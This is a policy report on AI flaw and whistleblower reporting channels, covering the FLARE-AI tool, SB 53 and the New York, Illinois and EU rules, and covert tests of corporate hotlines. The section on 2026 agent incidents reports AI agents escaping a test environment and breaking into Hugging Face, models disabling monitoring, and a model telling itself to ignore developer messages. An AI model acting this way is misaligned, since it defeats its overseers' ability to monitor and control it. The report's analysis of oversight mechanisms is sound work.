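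- **Knowing what counts.** Some systems took only security vulnerabilities, others only incidents that had already happened. They also classified harms in ways that don't translate easily from one system to another.
- **Asking for the right details.** The number of fields ranged from 7 on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a security database. Even so, most forms didn't ask separately for the model version or how the person had reached the model, which developers need to reproduce a flaw.
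- **Passing reports on.** Eight systems had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but there appeared to be no common format that computers could read.
- **Handling illegal material.** If a model produces child sexual abuse images, even keeping the evidence or sending it to the company may be a crime. Few systems warned reporters about this.

The third problem has no perfect solution, because longer forms help the people who must fix the flaw but make reporters more likely to give up.

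FLARE-AI, the open-source system that Longpre and colleagues built in response, starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the normal process and directs the person to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are compulsory, and people who want to give more detail can fill in up to about 30.

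The system suggests recipients based on the description. If the reporter names a model, its developer appears on the list, along with relevant security bodies and incident databases. She chooses who gets the report, and the system produces a version that each recipient's software can read. She can also download the report and send it herself, without FLARE-AI keeping a copy.

The paper describes automatic delivery to any of dozens of organisations, by email or a direct software connection. The public version doesn't do this yet. When Zhu and colleagues launched it on 1 July 2026, they called it a demo and said that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. The form and the download work, but FLARE-AI only lists the names of most recipients a user selects, and the user still has to contact them. A user who missed this could believe she had warned a dozen companies when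 most had heard nothing.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the tool sends reports into the coordination process at CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has helped arrange fixes for software flaws since 1988. This could be the most useful connection, because CERT/CC can contact several affected companies and agree with them on when to publish, although it can't make an AI developer take part.

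Longpre and colleagues have tested prototypes of FLARE-AI with security researchers, who filed reports on real flaws they had found earlier. After hearing the researchers' feedback, the team clarified terms and added "unknown" as an answer to questions that lacked it. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Even if every report were delivered, the design would depend on somebody reading the recipient's inbox. It protects reporters by not storing their reports centrally, but this also means it doesn't automatically record which companies answered and how quickly. Zhu and colleagues say they are working with recipients on monitoring and delivering reports. If they also kept the dates each company received and acknowledged a report, without the contents, they could compare its response times from year to year.

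## California's SB 53 and other legal duties

Most of the channels described so far are voluntary, and the companies that opened them could let them lapse. Since the start of 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to tell the state about certain incidents and to give certain staff an anonymous way to report dangers. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. None of these laws requires anyone outside a company to test whether its whistleblowing channel works.

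### Who is protected, and for saying what

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". Only large frontier developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, so a start-up with a very powerful model but few customers doesn't have to. No frontier developer may retaliate against whistleblowers, whatever its size.

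SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds last year's weapons-test results pasted into this year's file is probably covered if she works on testing, but probably not if she maintains the website and happened to notice. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former staff.

A covered employee can report two kinds of concern. One is that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful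 human oversight, or by evading human control.

The other kind of report is that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules, and this may prove more useful. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so violating the framework now breaks the law. If the company promised in its framework to run a weapons test before every release, the engineer can report a skipped test without persuading anyone that 50 people might die. Publishing the old numbers as new ones could be a second violation, because SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A colleague who isn't a covered employee can report the same violations under an older California whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves in place.

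Protection also depends on who receives the report. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, anyone with authority over the employee, and other covered employees with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists, outside evaluators such as METR, or the anonymous channel. A compliance officer who reads hotline reports may have no authority over the employee and may not be a covered employee, so a company could argue that SB 53 didn't protect a report to him about a danger that broke no law. A court might well reject this argument, since the California Legislature told courts to read the law liberally, but the employee would be taking a risk.

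Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure channel and the duty to remind staff of their rights, but considered the law's whistleblower protections inadequate overall.

### What the company has to keep doing

The internal channel must be a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. Three further duties recur after launch.

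SB 53 requires the company to update the reporter every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response. To update anonymous reporters, the company needs a two-way channel. OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for updates on AI safety concerns. SB 53 does, though it sets none for acknowledging a report or finishing an investigation.

At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It may exclude an officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing, but the clause doesn't require this, and it doesn't bar that person from running the investigation.

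Finally, the company must tell covered employees about their rights in one of two ways. It can keep a notice on display in the workplace, give new staff an equivalent notice and remind remote staff periodically. Or it can write to every covered employee at least once a year and make sure each one acknowledges the message. The yearly message is better for keeping a reporting channel working. A poster can stay up for years after its hotline has closed, but someone has to chase the acknowledgements and may hear from staff that a link no longer works.

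| Duty under SB 53 | How often | If no reports arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Provide an anonymous channel | At all times | Still applies, but nobody has to check it |
| Update the reporter | Monthly for each report | No updates are due |
| Share reports and responses with officers and directors | At least quarterly | There is nothing to share |
| Tell covered employees their rights | Permanent display, or a yearly letter | Still applies |

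SB 53 requires more than a nominal channel, but two of the three recurring duties start only when a report arrives. If the web form breaks and loses staff reports, the company will think it owes nobody an update, and its directors will see no reports for that quarter. A broken form is arguably no longer a reasonable process, but somebody has to notice that it is broken. A company could solve much of this problem by sending itself a test report each quarter. The tester should then receive an update within a month, and the report should appear in the directors' papers.

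### Going to court

An employee who believes the company punished her for reporting can sue. She has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor, which is the ordinary civil standard. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons independent of her report. These rules matter in disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissals, where the employer attributes the dismissal to misconduct but the employee attributes it to her warnings. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her reasonable legal fees.

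She can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues. The court must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to grant it. An appeal doesn't suspend the order, but the order can't stop the company from disciplining her for something unrelated.

These remedies suit someone who has already suffered retaliation, but they are less help if the company neglects its staff channel. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. SB 53 names no fine for failing to maintain the staff channel, though an employee might be able to sue over a missing one, and other parts of California's labour law may supply a penalty.

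A developer could change this by describing the channel and its testing schedule in its safety framework. Neglecting the tests would then violate the framework and expose the company to the fine. But that risk also gives a cautious lawyer a good reason to keep the channel out of the framework.

### Incident reports to the state

SB 53's second channel runs from developers and the public to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or Cal OES. Developers must use it to report any "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds:

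- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

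The last kind doesn't count if the model did it during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report is short and includes the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer can amend it later.

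The definition excludes some events that most people would expect developers to report to the government. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer wouldn't have to report it unless somebody was hurt. An employee could still report the theft if she thought it created a catastrophic danger, because the staff channel covers dangers as well as harms.

Cal OES must maintain its own portal for incident reports. It must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so even if the portal works, nobody has to read a warning from a member of the public. Large developers also use the portal to submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months unless they tell Cal OES in writing that they will follow another reasonable schedule.

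Incident reports, the risk summaries and reports from covered employees are exempt from California's public records law. This protects reporters and trade secrets, but outsiders can't request the files to see how the state handled them. The first official figures are due in January 2027, when Cal OES must start producing yearly summaries of incidents and the attorney general must start producing them for employee reports. In May 2026 the portal's web page showed no count.

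Each yearly summary will cover the reports that officials have reviewed since the previous one, so a report left unread all year would not appear. Readers could see a backlog if Cal OES also published how many reports it had received and how long it took to open them.

### Whether the 2026 agent incidents qualified

SB 53 probably did not require a report when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two of the law's four kinds of incident require death or injury, and neither is known to have occurred.

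An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the behaviours on the law's list, but the list applies only to risks of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing public suggests that this attack came close to that. A lawyer could still argue that a catastrophic risk had materialised, since the risk could have caused enormous harm even though the attack caused little. The statute doesn't clearly exclude that reading, but a company's lawyers wouldn't volunteer it.

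The remaining possibility is deception. The agents escaped their test environment and communicated through channels OpenAI hadn't authorised, but escaping doesn't necessarily involve deception. Because the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI could also say the exemption for evaluations applied, although an evaluation of hacking skill isn't obviously designed to elicit deception of the people running it.

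Some less famous cases come closer than the break-in to being reportable. OpenAI disclosed two in which models disabled monitoring systems during a task, and another in which a model wrote itself instructions to ignore messages from developers. Both behaviours could subvert a developer's controls. Whether OpenAI had to report them would depend on whether the models used deception and whether the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and reasonable engineers could disagree about that. Tyler Johnston's view that the transparency laws wouldn't cover the summer's events looks right for most of them, but is less certain for these three.

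OpenAI makes the first decision about whether an incident qualifies for reporting under SB 53. The law doesn't require a developer to record why it decided an incident didn't qualify, and reports to Cal OES are confidential, so an outsider can't tell whether a company filed a report or decided against it after little consideration.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally tougher on fines than SB 53, but the amendments in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* brought most of the act into line with California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The three laws share their main definitions almost word for word, including the four kinds of critical safety incident, so the doubts about the 2026 cases would arise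 in all three states.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Anonymous staff channel | Large developers | Not required | Large developers |
| Updates to the reporter | Monthly | Not required | Monthly |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| First yearly summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
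| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Not required | Covers the safety framework |

The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois affects how a company has to run its internal incident channel. In both states, the time starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. If nobody reads the channel's inbox from Friday to Monday, most of that time could pass before anyone opens the message. Under California's 15-day deadline, the inbox could go unread for a week and the developer would still have time to report.

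New York and Illinois also require large developers to give the state three named contacts. Developers must renew these details every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if they change materially. This is a good rule because the state can still reach the company if one contact leaves. Both states also charge large developers for the cost of running the system, which should help pay for people to read the reports. SB 53 doesn't require developers to name contacts or pay these charges.

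The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out. New York's general whistleblower statute does cover staff who report legal violations or substantial and specific dangers to public safety, and they can also use the attorney general's portal. But no New York law requires AI developers to give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel.

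Illinois copied California's staff channel closely but left out the special rules for lawsuits. It instead amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who reports a violation of SB 315 in good faith, including people outside safety roles. The Illinois law also seems to contain a drafting mistake, because the clause that keeps employees' reports out of public records refers to reports made under Section 30, while employees report under Section 20. Other exemptions may well protect the reports, and legislators could easily correct the number. Until they do, an employee's lawyer would have to warn her that the clause may not cover her report.

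### What the Illinois auditors will examine

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats this requirement as the main difference from California's and New York's laws. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

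The audit checks compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10, which covers the safety framework and related publications. It therefore doesn't automatically cover incident reports to the state (Section 15) or the staff channel (Section 20).

The audit may indirectly cover part of the incident channel, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the auditor checks whether the developer follows the framework. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail. To do both properly, an auditor would want to know what happens after an engineer flags an incident. The audit is less likely to cover the staff whistleblowing channel, because the auditor has no clear duty to examine it if the company leaves it out of the framework.

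Another clause suggests that legislators intended wider audits. Illinois may let developers follow a federal standard instead of its own rules only if that standard requires audits of both catastrophic risk assessments and incident reporting. The clause describes these audits as equivalent to those Illinois requires, although Section 10 never mentions auditing incident reports. A court or the state agency might use this to read the audit duty more broadly, but adding Sections 15 and 20 to the audit clause would be simpler.

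The audit could be useful even within its present limits. An auditor is free to send a test report. The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterward, so a later auditor could compare one year with another. The developer must also publish a redacted copy within 30 days, but it may forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes, which would make careful comparison harder.

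The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would also require yearly outside checks. The verifier would assess whether a developer had followed its framework and whether the developer's statements to the state about catastrophic risk matched the verifier's findings. These checks might expose a misleading incident report, but they wouldn't cover a whistleblowing channel for staff, since the RAISE Act doesn't require one. From 2029, developers could use only verifiers accredited by the state.

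Two California bills concern auditors. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. SB 813 would let private organisations approved by the state certify developers' safety practices. Rules like these can make auditors more trustworthy, but auditors still won't find a hotline that doesn't work unless their job includes checking it.

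### The European rules

The EU's 2019 whistleblowing directive applies to companies in general and requires those with at least 50 workers to run an internal reporting channel. An impartial person or department must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive also protects contractors, former staff, job applicants and people who help a whistleblower, most of whom SB 53 leaves out. Since August 2026, it has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

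Each EU country provides the protection through its own laws. An engineer in San Francisco might be able to send a report through the AI Office's online tool, but would have trouble relying on French or German employment law if her American employer then fired her.

Companies whose models pose systemic risks must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign, sets the deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The cybersecurity category includes stolen weights and cyberattacks, even if nobody is hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this category far better than it fits SB 53, provided the Act applied to the models involved. That is less certain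 for a model the company hadn't released.

The Code also comes closer than any of the American laws to addressing whether people use a channel. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they know the channels and feel comfortable raising concerns, and internal channels that people actively use and that lead to action. These are only examples, so a company could sign the Code and never run the survey. The directive requires national authorities to review their own reporting procedures at least every three years, but it does not require companies to review theirs.

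### The gap in federal law

American federal law protects whistleblowers subject by subject, so someone who reports securities fraud has different rights from someone who reports a hazard at a nuclear plant. No federal statute specifically protects an employee who reports that a new AI model is dangerous. If the danger doesn't involve a violation of an existing rule, the employee may have no federal protection, and their rights will depend on the state where they work.

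Even where a federal law applies, an employee who reports only internally can lose some of her rights. The leading case is *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, said it had fired him after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management. He hadn't told the Securities and Exchange Commission. The court ruled unanimously that the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, didn't protect him from retaliation, because it defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the commission.

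An older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, protects internal reports of fraud at public companies. But it generally gives the employee only 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, while Dodd-Frank allows years, lets her go directly to court and provides double back pay. The ruling therefore gives an employee with evidence that her company misled investors about safety tests a reason to go to the commission before using the company's own channel, even if that channel works well. SB 53 avoids this problem in principle by protecting reports to managers, though the doubt about who reads the hotline still applies.

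Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it was still pending in November 2026. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the danger breaks no law, and it would cover reports made inside the company. It would also stop employers from using arbitration agreements to keep retaliation cases out of court. Because the bill deals only with retaliation, it wouldn't require developers to run a reporting channel or check that it works.

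In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, a week before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports. States that don't comply risk losing federal broadband money, according to Government Technology. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remained in force. Congress could override it, and by its own terms SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress replaced the state rules without requiring an anonymous reporting channel for staff, it would remove the only legal duty on AI developers in the United States to provide one.

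### Trade secrets and paperwork

Developers worry that a report to the government could reveal how their models work or describe a weakness that an attacker could use. The state laws address much of this concern by keeping reports out of public records and letting companies redact what they publish. In California, officials must also strongly consider trade secrets and cybersecurity before passing a report to another agency. Developers may still reasonably fear a leak from the agency, but they already trust their lawyers, hotline suppliers and cloud providers with similar secrets, and an incident report needs only a short, plain statement.

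The other complaint is that the rules are burdensome, especially for a company that has to follow different ones in every state. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California adopted a narrower version, which lets Cal OES accept a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as the state's.

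SB 53 looks like a modest burden for the companies it covers. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for developers' safety disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Only companies with more than $500 million in revenue must provide the anonymous channel, and most of them already had a hotline. Morrison Foerster expects New York's amendments to make it somewhat easier to comply in several states at once.

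The complaint is stronger against the 72-hour deadline, which could take the people who understand an incident away from containing it. A short first report that the company can amend later is a sensible solution, and all three states allow one. But it works only if someone has already learned of the incident through the internal channel.

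## What field tests of other organisations' hotlines found

SB 53 requires a reporting channel but doesn't require anyone to check that it works. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has done the same since 2002 for listed companies, which must accept anonymous reports about questionable accounting. Checking these hotlines falls outside an auditor's usual work, and regulators historically didn't do it either. In 2017 a Harvard Business School researcher tested the hotlines of nearly 250 large companies. His paper, *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes 2020), reports that a fifth had a fault that hindered reporting and about a tenth didn't respond in time.

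### How Soltes ran the test

*The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018) gives the study's design and detailed figures. It is a working paper from two years before the journal article, so some numbers may have changed slightly by publication. Soltes began with 3,643 listed companies incorporated in the United States, kept the 685 in two indexes of large and medium-sized firms, and drew 250 of those at random. He expected limiting the sample to these firms to make hotlines look better than they are across the whole market, because large firms are more likely to have a compliance department.

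He first checked whether a person could get as far as making a report. He looked up each hotline, usually in the company's published code of conduct, then rang every phone line and followed every web link. Once someone on the phone confirmed that he could report anonymously, he said he would call back later and hung up. He couldn't check email addresses without sending a message, so he tested them only at companies that were due to receive one of his messages.

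He then submitted up to four questions about possible misconduct to each company, through the web form or by email if there was no form. He dropped his plan to use the phone as well because operators recorded the same story so differently that companies would have been responding to different reports. One line also cut him off twice, after 11 and 13 minutes. Experienced compliance officers helped him choose realistic stories, and he made the wording more casual because his first drafts were too precise and tidy to pass for real reports.

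Soltes spread the messages over two months and randomised their order. About two weeks after each one, he checked whether the company had replied, not counting automatic acknowledgements.

### Where the hotlines failed

Soltes found no obstacle at 182 of the 250 companies and at least one at 49, for a total of 53 obstacles. He couldn't test the other 19, because some companies showed hotline details only to people who could log in to the intranet.

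| Route | Obstacle | Times found |
|---|---|---|
| Web | Link leads to the hotline supplier's general home page, or similar | 20 |
| Web | Form demands details, such as a location, but doesn't list the right ones | 13 |
| Web | Page loads with an error | 6 |
| Web | Page loads only some of the time | 2 |
| Web | Link leads to the company's home page | 1 |
| Web | Company gives conflicting links | 1 |
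| Email | Message bounces back | 4 |
| Email | Address accepts messages only from company accounts | 1 |
| Phone | Line is disconnected | 2 |
| Phone | Number is wrong | 1 |
| Phone | Person answering doesn't know it is the hotline | 1 |
| Phone | Line is unavailable during its stated hours | 1 |

A determined employee could get past some of these faults. If the link leads to the supplier's home page, she can ask a colleague for the right one, although asking reveals that she wants it. Soltes also listed the faults that effectively block a report, such as dead phone lines and bounced emails. These account for 16 of the 53 faults, so at most 16 companies, or about 7% of those he could test, had a broken route. Many of these companies also had another route that worked.

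Phone lines did much better than web pages. They accounted for only five of the obstacles, although more companies had a phone line than a web page.

Two of the faults undermined anonymity. At one company, the person who answered told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to ring him back and offer to take an anonymous report. Another company's email address for anonymous reports rejected any message that didn't come from a company account. An internal tester using her work account would have missed this fault.

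Soltes also found that 13% of the companies discouraged anonymous reports in their codes of conduct, for example by warning that such reports might be impossible to investigate. Companies with more recent regulatory violations were more likely to do this.

The obstacles were harder to predict. Companies whose financial controls looked stronger were more likely to have them. Soltes suggests that fewer people may use the hotline at such companies, so faults would go unnoticed. If he is right, an AI developer that rarely receives a safety report has more reason to worry about faults in its web form than a company that receives one every day.

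### How companies answered

The table shows what happened to the 638 questions. "No reply" includes cases that a company closed without answering.

| What the message asked about | Sent | No reply in two weeks | Average days to reply | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending a car park for a school event to a councillor who may later vote on the company's zoning | 152 | 9.9% | 5.1 | 116 |
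| A supervisor's advice to delay paying invoices | 161 | 7.5% | 4.1 | 175 |
| A colleague photographed at a neo-Nazi rally | 164 | 11.6% | 4.2 | 135 |
| A non-drinker losing clients to colleagues who drink | 161 | 11.2% | 5.3 | 145 |

The differences in reply rates could be due to chance. Companies answered the invoice question about a day faster and at greater length than the car park and drinking questions, but they handled accounting and workplace concerns in broadly similar ways. None of the messages concerned technical safety, so the study can't show whether staff who usually deal with harassment complaints would recognise a skipped weapons test as urgent.

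In 2018 Soltes concluded from the 90% response rate that critics exaggerate when they say companies ignore their hotlines. The summary of the published article instead emphasises the 10% that didn't respond in time. Both readings are fair, but an engineer with one report to make and three weeks until release would probably care more about the 10%.

Companies that replied quickly could still give bad answers. When asked about the car park, 46 companies gave a definite answer without asking for more information, split almost evenly between yes and no. One saw a chance to be a good neighbour, while another said its anti-corruption and lobbying policies specifically prohibited it. On the invoice question, some companies warned of financial fraud and others saw ordinary cash management. Two treated it as a matter for human resources, much as the case handler in the earlier example mistook the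 engineer's report for a complaint about paperwork.

Replies to the invoice question were also more likely to call the matter serious if a named person signed them (18%, compared with 4% of the others). Soltes doesn't establish why, but the difference fits his suspicion that individuals and procedures matter more than the type of company.

### The ethics of an invented report

Invented reports deceive the people who read them and take up their time. The university's research ethics board decided that the study didn't involve human subjects, because the messages went to firms and not to individuals. Its lawyers were more worried, because a company that spent money investigating a false report might sue for fraudulent misrepresentation.

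Soltes therefore asked about things that might happen, used words such as "suppose", and left out the details a company would need for a costly investigation. If a form required him to say whether he was an employee, he left the default answer and added that he wished to ask anonymously without giving his actual position. He answered no follow-up questions and agreed not to name any company.

Because of these precautions, he could see only how companies first replied, not how they would have investigated. Staff at the 49 companies whose hotlines had obstacles also can't tell from the paper that theirs was one of them.

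An AI developer that tests its own channel, or invites someone else to, can avoid most of the legal problem by agreeing to the test in advance. It can tell case handlers that tests take place, but not when. It would still need a rule for ending a test before investigators question an innocent colleague or delay work on a real report.

### Whether the broken hotlines had once worked

Soltes hypothesises that companies set up a working hotline and then fail to maintain it, but his study can't confirm this because he tested each hotline at only one time. In a single test, a link that someone mistyped on the first day looks the same as one that broke last year. The 2024 test of AI companies' public channels has the same limitation. Soltes calls for research that follows hotlines over time.

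Some companies may also have given staff a newer, working link that outsiders couldn't see. That might explain why a public document has a wrong address, but not why an employee doesn't know she is supposed to take the reports.

Outside suppliers ran more than 90% of the phone hotlines and nearly all the web pages. Soltes infers from the faulty pages that some client companies hadn't noticed their supplier's mistakes. In other cases the company had published the wrong link. The arrangement makes it easy for each side to assume that the other is checking. NAVEX, which ran Anthropic's hotline when AIWI reviewed it in December 2025, was one of the two suppliers that dominated the sample. The study doesn't suggest that NAVEX's pages were worse than others, but companies that hire an established supplier still need to test the link.

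### Covert calls to the Veterans Crisis Line

Government inspectors have examined the Veterans Crisis Line several times, so its record shows more about what happens after a test. The line is a suicide-prevention service run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), not a whistleblowing channel. Its callers may need help within seconds, and they don't share whistleblowers' fear that the person they report will find out.

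In July and August 2015, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, contacted the Veterans Crisis Line without saying who they were. GAO's *Veterans Crisis Line* (2016) reports that they called during randomly chosen ten-minute periods, day and night. They used 20 phone numbers with random area codes so that caller ID wouldn't identify them, and two analysts separately timed each recording. They completed 119 calls, 15 online chats and 14 text messages.

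VA aimed to answer 90% of calls at its main centre within 30 seconds. GAO estimated that VA answered 73% within that time, give or take nine percentage points, and that 99% of callers reached someone within two minutes. VA's own figures for calls were consistent with these estimates. All 15 chats got an answer within a minute, but four of the 14 texts never got one.

VA relied on its supplier to monitor the text service, and officials told GAO that the supplier hadn't reported any problems. The supplier told GAO that nobody routinely tested the service. When GAO asked what might have gone wrong, the supplier mentioned frozen software, incompatible browsers and an alert sound too quiet for staff to hear.

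Fourteen texts are too few to estimate how often the service failed, and GAO didn't claim otherwise. The tests may also have caused some of the failures. GAO sent its texts through an internet service, and the supplier said that some sending devices didn't work with VA's software. VA's staff also gave priority to texts that showed signs of a crisis, and GAO's messages contained only a greeting, such as "Hi". But a veteran in trouble might start with "Hi", so it was reasonable to test whether anyone would answer such a message.

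In its written reply, VA said that 98% of callers who completed a survey at the end of their call were satisfied. That survey left out callers who gave up waiting. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it judged its whistleblowing channel by surveying only people whose reports had reached an investigator.

VA accepted all of GAO's recommendations, and by July 2016 it had introduced regular tests of its texts, phones and chats, according to GAO. In *Veterans Crisis Line*, Bagdoyan and Williamson (2017) told Congress that the recommendation to set measurable performance targets was still open in March 2017. VA documented those targets that July.

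VA's inspector general found problems that GAO's calls had missed or that the new tests didn't solve. In February 2016 it had reported that some calls went to voicemail, according to The Hill's *Watchdog*, whereas when GAO's calls reached the line, a person always answered in under four minutes. A year later the inspector general found that more than a quarter of calls were still going to backup centres (Shane, 2017).

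The text service looked much better by GAO's 2025 review. Staff answered 98% of texts and chats from fiscal year 2021 to 2024, according to Task & Purpose. That figure isn't directly comparable with the covert test because it comes from data on the line's contacts, which might not include texts that never arrived.

The same review also found that, to reduce waiting times, the line had begun in 2024 to send its ordinary staff more of the calls meant for a specialist unit that dealt with abusive or disruptive callers. Most of these staff lacked the training for such calls, according to *'Complex' Veterans Crisis Line Calls Passed Off to Undertrained Responders* (2025). A covert caller who measured only waiting times might have recorded the change as an improvement.

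AI developers could copy several parts of GAO's method. They should test each route separately, since the phone line can work when texting doesn't, and ask their supplier when it last ran a test. They should make the test look like a real message. But everyone would notice 119 test calls in two months on a whistleblowing channel that receives a few reports a year.

### What American prosecutors ask

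The US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* lists questions for prosecutors to ask about a company under investigation, including whether it periodically tests its hotline, for example by tracking a report from start to finish. A company can track a real or an invented report, and a real one will also show who investigated it and what they did.

The guidance is not law, so a company doesn't break any rule by leaving its hotline untested. The guidance matters once prosecutors suspect a crime, because they can consider the quality of the compliance programme when deciding whether to bring charges. According to Soltes, an effective programme can also reduce a fine under the federal sentencing guidelines by as much as 95%.

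This gives AI developers some reason to test their hotlines, but a weak one on safety matters. If the engineer's company skipped its weapons test without committing a federal crime, prosecutors would have no reason to ask about the hotline.

Soltes also criticises the timing of prosecutors' assessments. He writes that prosecutors have typically waited until after charging a company and then relied on it to show that its programme works, although the company is supposed to get credit for the programme it had at the time of the misconduct. He suggests that the FBI call the hotline before prosecutors decide on charges. That would catch a line that was still disconnected, but not one the company had repaired since the misconduct. Dated records of earlier tests would be better evidence of whether the hotline worked when staff needed it.

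### Whether more reports are a bad sign

A hotline can pass every test and still receive few reports. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) linked higher report counts with fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits. AIWI cites this study to reassure boards.

Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* points out that a high number of reports can be a good sign, because staff who think reporting is futile keep quiet. Reports also help a company find trouble sooner. Soltes cites a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which frauds uncovered by a tip had typically lasted 17 months, compared with 24 months for those found by external auditors and 36 for those found by law enforcement.

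Stubben and Welch acknowledge that NAVEX supplied the reports for the study and that a project of the watchdog Good Jobs First supplied the data on government fines. NAVEX sells hotlines, so it benefits from the finding. Its 2018 summary, *Strength in Numbers*, claims only a correlation with better business performance. A later NAVEX advertisement, *Whistleblowing & Corporate Reputation*, promises more, including up to 46% fewer negative news stories and fines lower by as much as $8 million. A correlation isn't enough reason to expect a company to achieve either just by encouraging more reports.

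Safety reports could easily go unnoticed in a company's total, judging by NAVEX's 2016 figures, which Soltes quotes. The median was 1.4 reports per 100 employees, with 72% of reports about workplace matters and 2% about accounting. At those rates, an AI company with 5,000 staff would receive about 70 reports a year. If safety concerns were as rare as accounting ones, only one or two of the 70 would be about safety. A dispute over bonuses could then double the total even if safety reports had stopped.

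### What a test report cannot measure

A company can answer reports promptly and then do nothing useful with them. The security company ADT received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year on its hotline. In an article that Soltes quotes, ADT's forensic audit manager wrote that nobody adequately investigated the actionable ones before 2014. He later found more than seven calls, going back two years, about a scheme that cost ADT over $100,000. Investigating the first call properly might have kept the loss to $7,000. A test report during those years could have shown that the hotline took calls without revealing that they weren't adequately investigated.

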